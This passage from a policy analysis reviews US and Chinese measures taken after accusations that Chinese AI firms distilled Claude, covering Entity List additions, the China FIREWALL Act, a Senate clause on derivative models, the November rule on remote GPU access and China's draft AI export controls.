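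In mid-October Zhou found that the United States had still not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to its Entity List in response to distillation. In late November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, most of them connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the department acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say that any had done so. It will refuse licences to supply them by default.

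One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If that is right, the United States has penalised a subsidiary of one of the six accused companies since the advisory, but over chips rather than the alleged copying.

Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025. This may have slowed the company by making chips harder to get, but it evidently didn't stop Z.AI from building GLM-5.2 or, if Anthropic is right, from collecting Claude's reasoning 17 months after the listing. The list restricts what suppliers may send to a company, so it does little to stop Americans from downloading a model the company has already published.

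### Bills on government use of Chinese models

Members of Congress have proposed to keep Chinese models out of the government. On 1 October Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House of Representatives. It would ban federal agencies from buying or using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any they already had. The White House budget office would have 60 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. According to Zhou, the bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

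The ban would extend to software built on such models. Cursor, for example, might be unable to sell Composer 2 to a federal agency because it is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Zhou expects the ban to discourage use of the models outside government too, since a company that serves both federal and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 is narrower in one way because it applies only to the Defense Department, which would have to ban the purchase and use of models from a list of Chinese companies. The companies Zhou names include all six accused companies except StepFun, as well as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which the agencies did not accuse. The ban would apply even if a listed company had never used Claude.

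The Senate clause also covers "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation (storing a model's weights with less precise numbers) or merging the weights of several models. Without this provision, a supplier could slightly adjust a Chinese model, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon.

It is hard to say what counts as "substantially." Composer 2 probably qualifies, because Cursor built it from Moonshot's weights. Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Super and Thinking Machines' Inkling have no Chinese weights but learned partly from Chinese models' answers. To apply the clause to them, the Pentagon would have to decide how much a model derives from another model whose answers it learned from, a question nobody has settled for Kimi K3 and Claude either. The Pentagon would also depend heavily on what developers chose to disclose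 about their training data.

Both measures were still proposals when Zhou wrote in mid-October. On 3 December, lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter chip controls to the defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

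The two measures would reduce the Chinese companies' sales to the US government, which are probably small already, but they would have a larger effect on American companies that build on Chinese models. Neither measure would punish anyone for distilling an American model or create the crime that Benjamin Jensen proposed to Congress in 2025.

### The November chip rule

American controls on advanced chips used to depend mainly on where the chips went. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia instead. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to restrict such rentals. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

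The new licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. If a data centre in Malaysia rents thousands of chips to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the subsidiary counts because Alibaba has its headquarters in China.

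The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the transaction. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Because the rule is an "interim final" one, the bureau could bring it into force without first asking for public comment.

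John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect America's lead in AI. The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule does not make Lawler's bill redundant, because the Commerce Department can withdraw its rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

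Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen partly support a common objection to chip controls, that they encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. He said China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but has ordered few because it is trying to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could still slow Chinese AI training for some time.

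The bureau says it aims to prevent companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. It did not give distillation as a reason in the statements that ABC News and Johnson quote. The more immediate background was the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so diplomacy seems to have slowed chip measures too.

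### How far distillation weakens the chip controls

Distillation could still have been a reason for the rule, given Anthropic's argument that a company can get round chip controls by buying Claude's answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the work of producing the answers is not the main loss. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain up to 3.8 trillion tokens at the top of Lambert's range. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but with an assumed 100 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, the total would be

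2 × 100 billion × 3.8 trillion = 7.6 × 10²³ operations

This is about 23% of the computation DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. It would take about 615,000 GPU-hours at the speed V3's chips achieved, and cost $1.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating answers than when training a model, so the real cost could be several times higher. It would probably still be well below the $57 million the answers would have cost at the price assumed earlier.

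Alibaba would therefore have paid mostly for what Claude had learned. Anthropic had already used far more computing power to train Claude, and the controls exist to keep Chinese companies from doing that kind of training. Distillation weakens the controls to the extent that Claude's answers pass on the results of that training. But a company still needs its own chips to make use of the answers, so the rule limits how much it can gain from them. Distillation is thus a reasonable argument for tighter chip controls, though the Commerce Department didn't rely on it.

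The table separates the American measures by the reason given for them.

| Measure | Main reason given | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| The September advisory | Unauthorised distillation | Published; its recommendations are voluntary |
| Sanctions or listings over distillation | Unauthorised distillation | Raised as options in July; unused as of mid-October, and apparently since |
| Adding DeepSeek and over 100 others to the Entity List | Help to China's military and intelligence services, in DeepSeek's case | Approved by a panel; withheld as of June |
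| China FIREWALL Act | The models' foreign origin | Introduced in the House on 1 October; not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | The models' Chinese origin, including models derived from them | Proposed; the bill was unsettled on 3 December |
| Lawler's bill on remote access | Gaps in the chip controls | Passed by the House |
| Rule on overseas data centres | Gaps in the chip controls | In force since 19 November |
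| Adding Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List | Risk of chip diversion | Final rule, dated for publication on 25 November |

### China's export controls

In September, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies before exporting them, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

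The proposal came five weeks after the advisory, but the ministry's stated aims do not include responding to the accusation. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or papers, is exempt. The proposal would therefore be a poor way to retaliate in kind, because an American developer could still collect answers from Chinese models through an API, or download the published weights of Qwen and Kimi and generate answers itself.

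Beijing could still use the draft in a later dispute. It could refuse permission for a Chinese company's most advanced unpublished model, and American customers would then be unable to run that model on their own machines.

The ministry's condition for countermeasures, taken literally, has probably not been met, because Washington justified its November measures by citing the risk of chip diversion and gaps in the chip controls. Listing Moonshot over Kimi K3 would meet it. American officials could avoid that by basing the listing on the banned chips they accused Moonshot of using in July, though Beijing might call this a pretext as well. Trump has some reason not to test the threat soon, because he is due to meet Xi again in Miami in mid-December and the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
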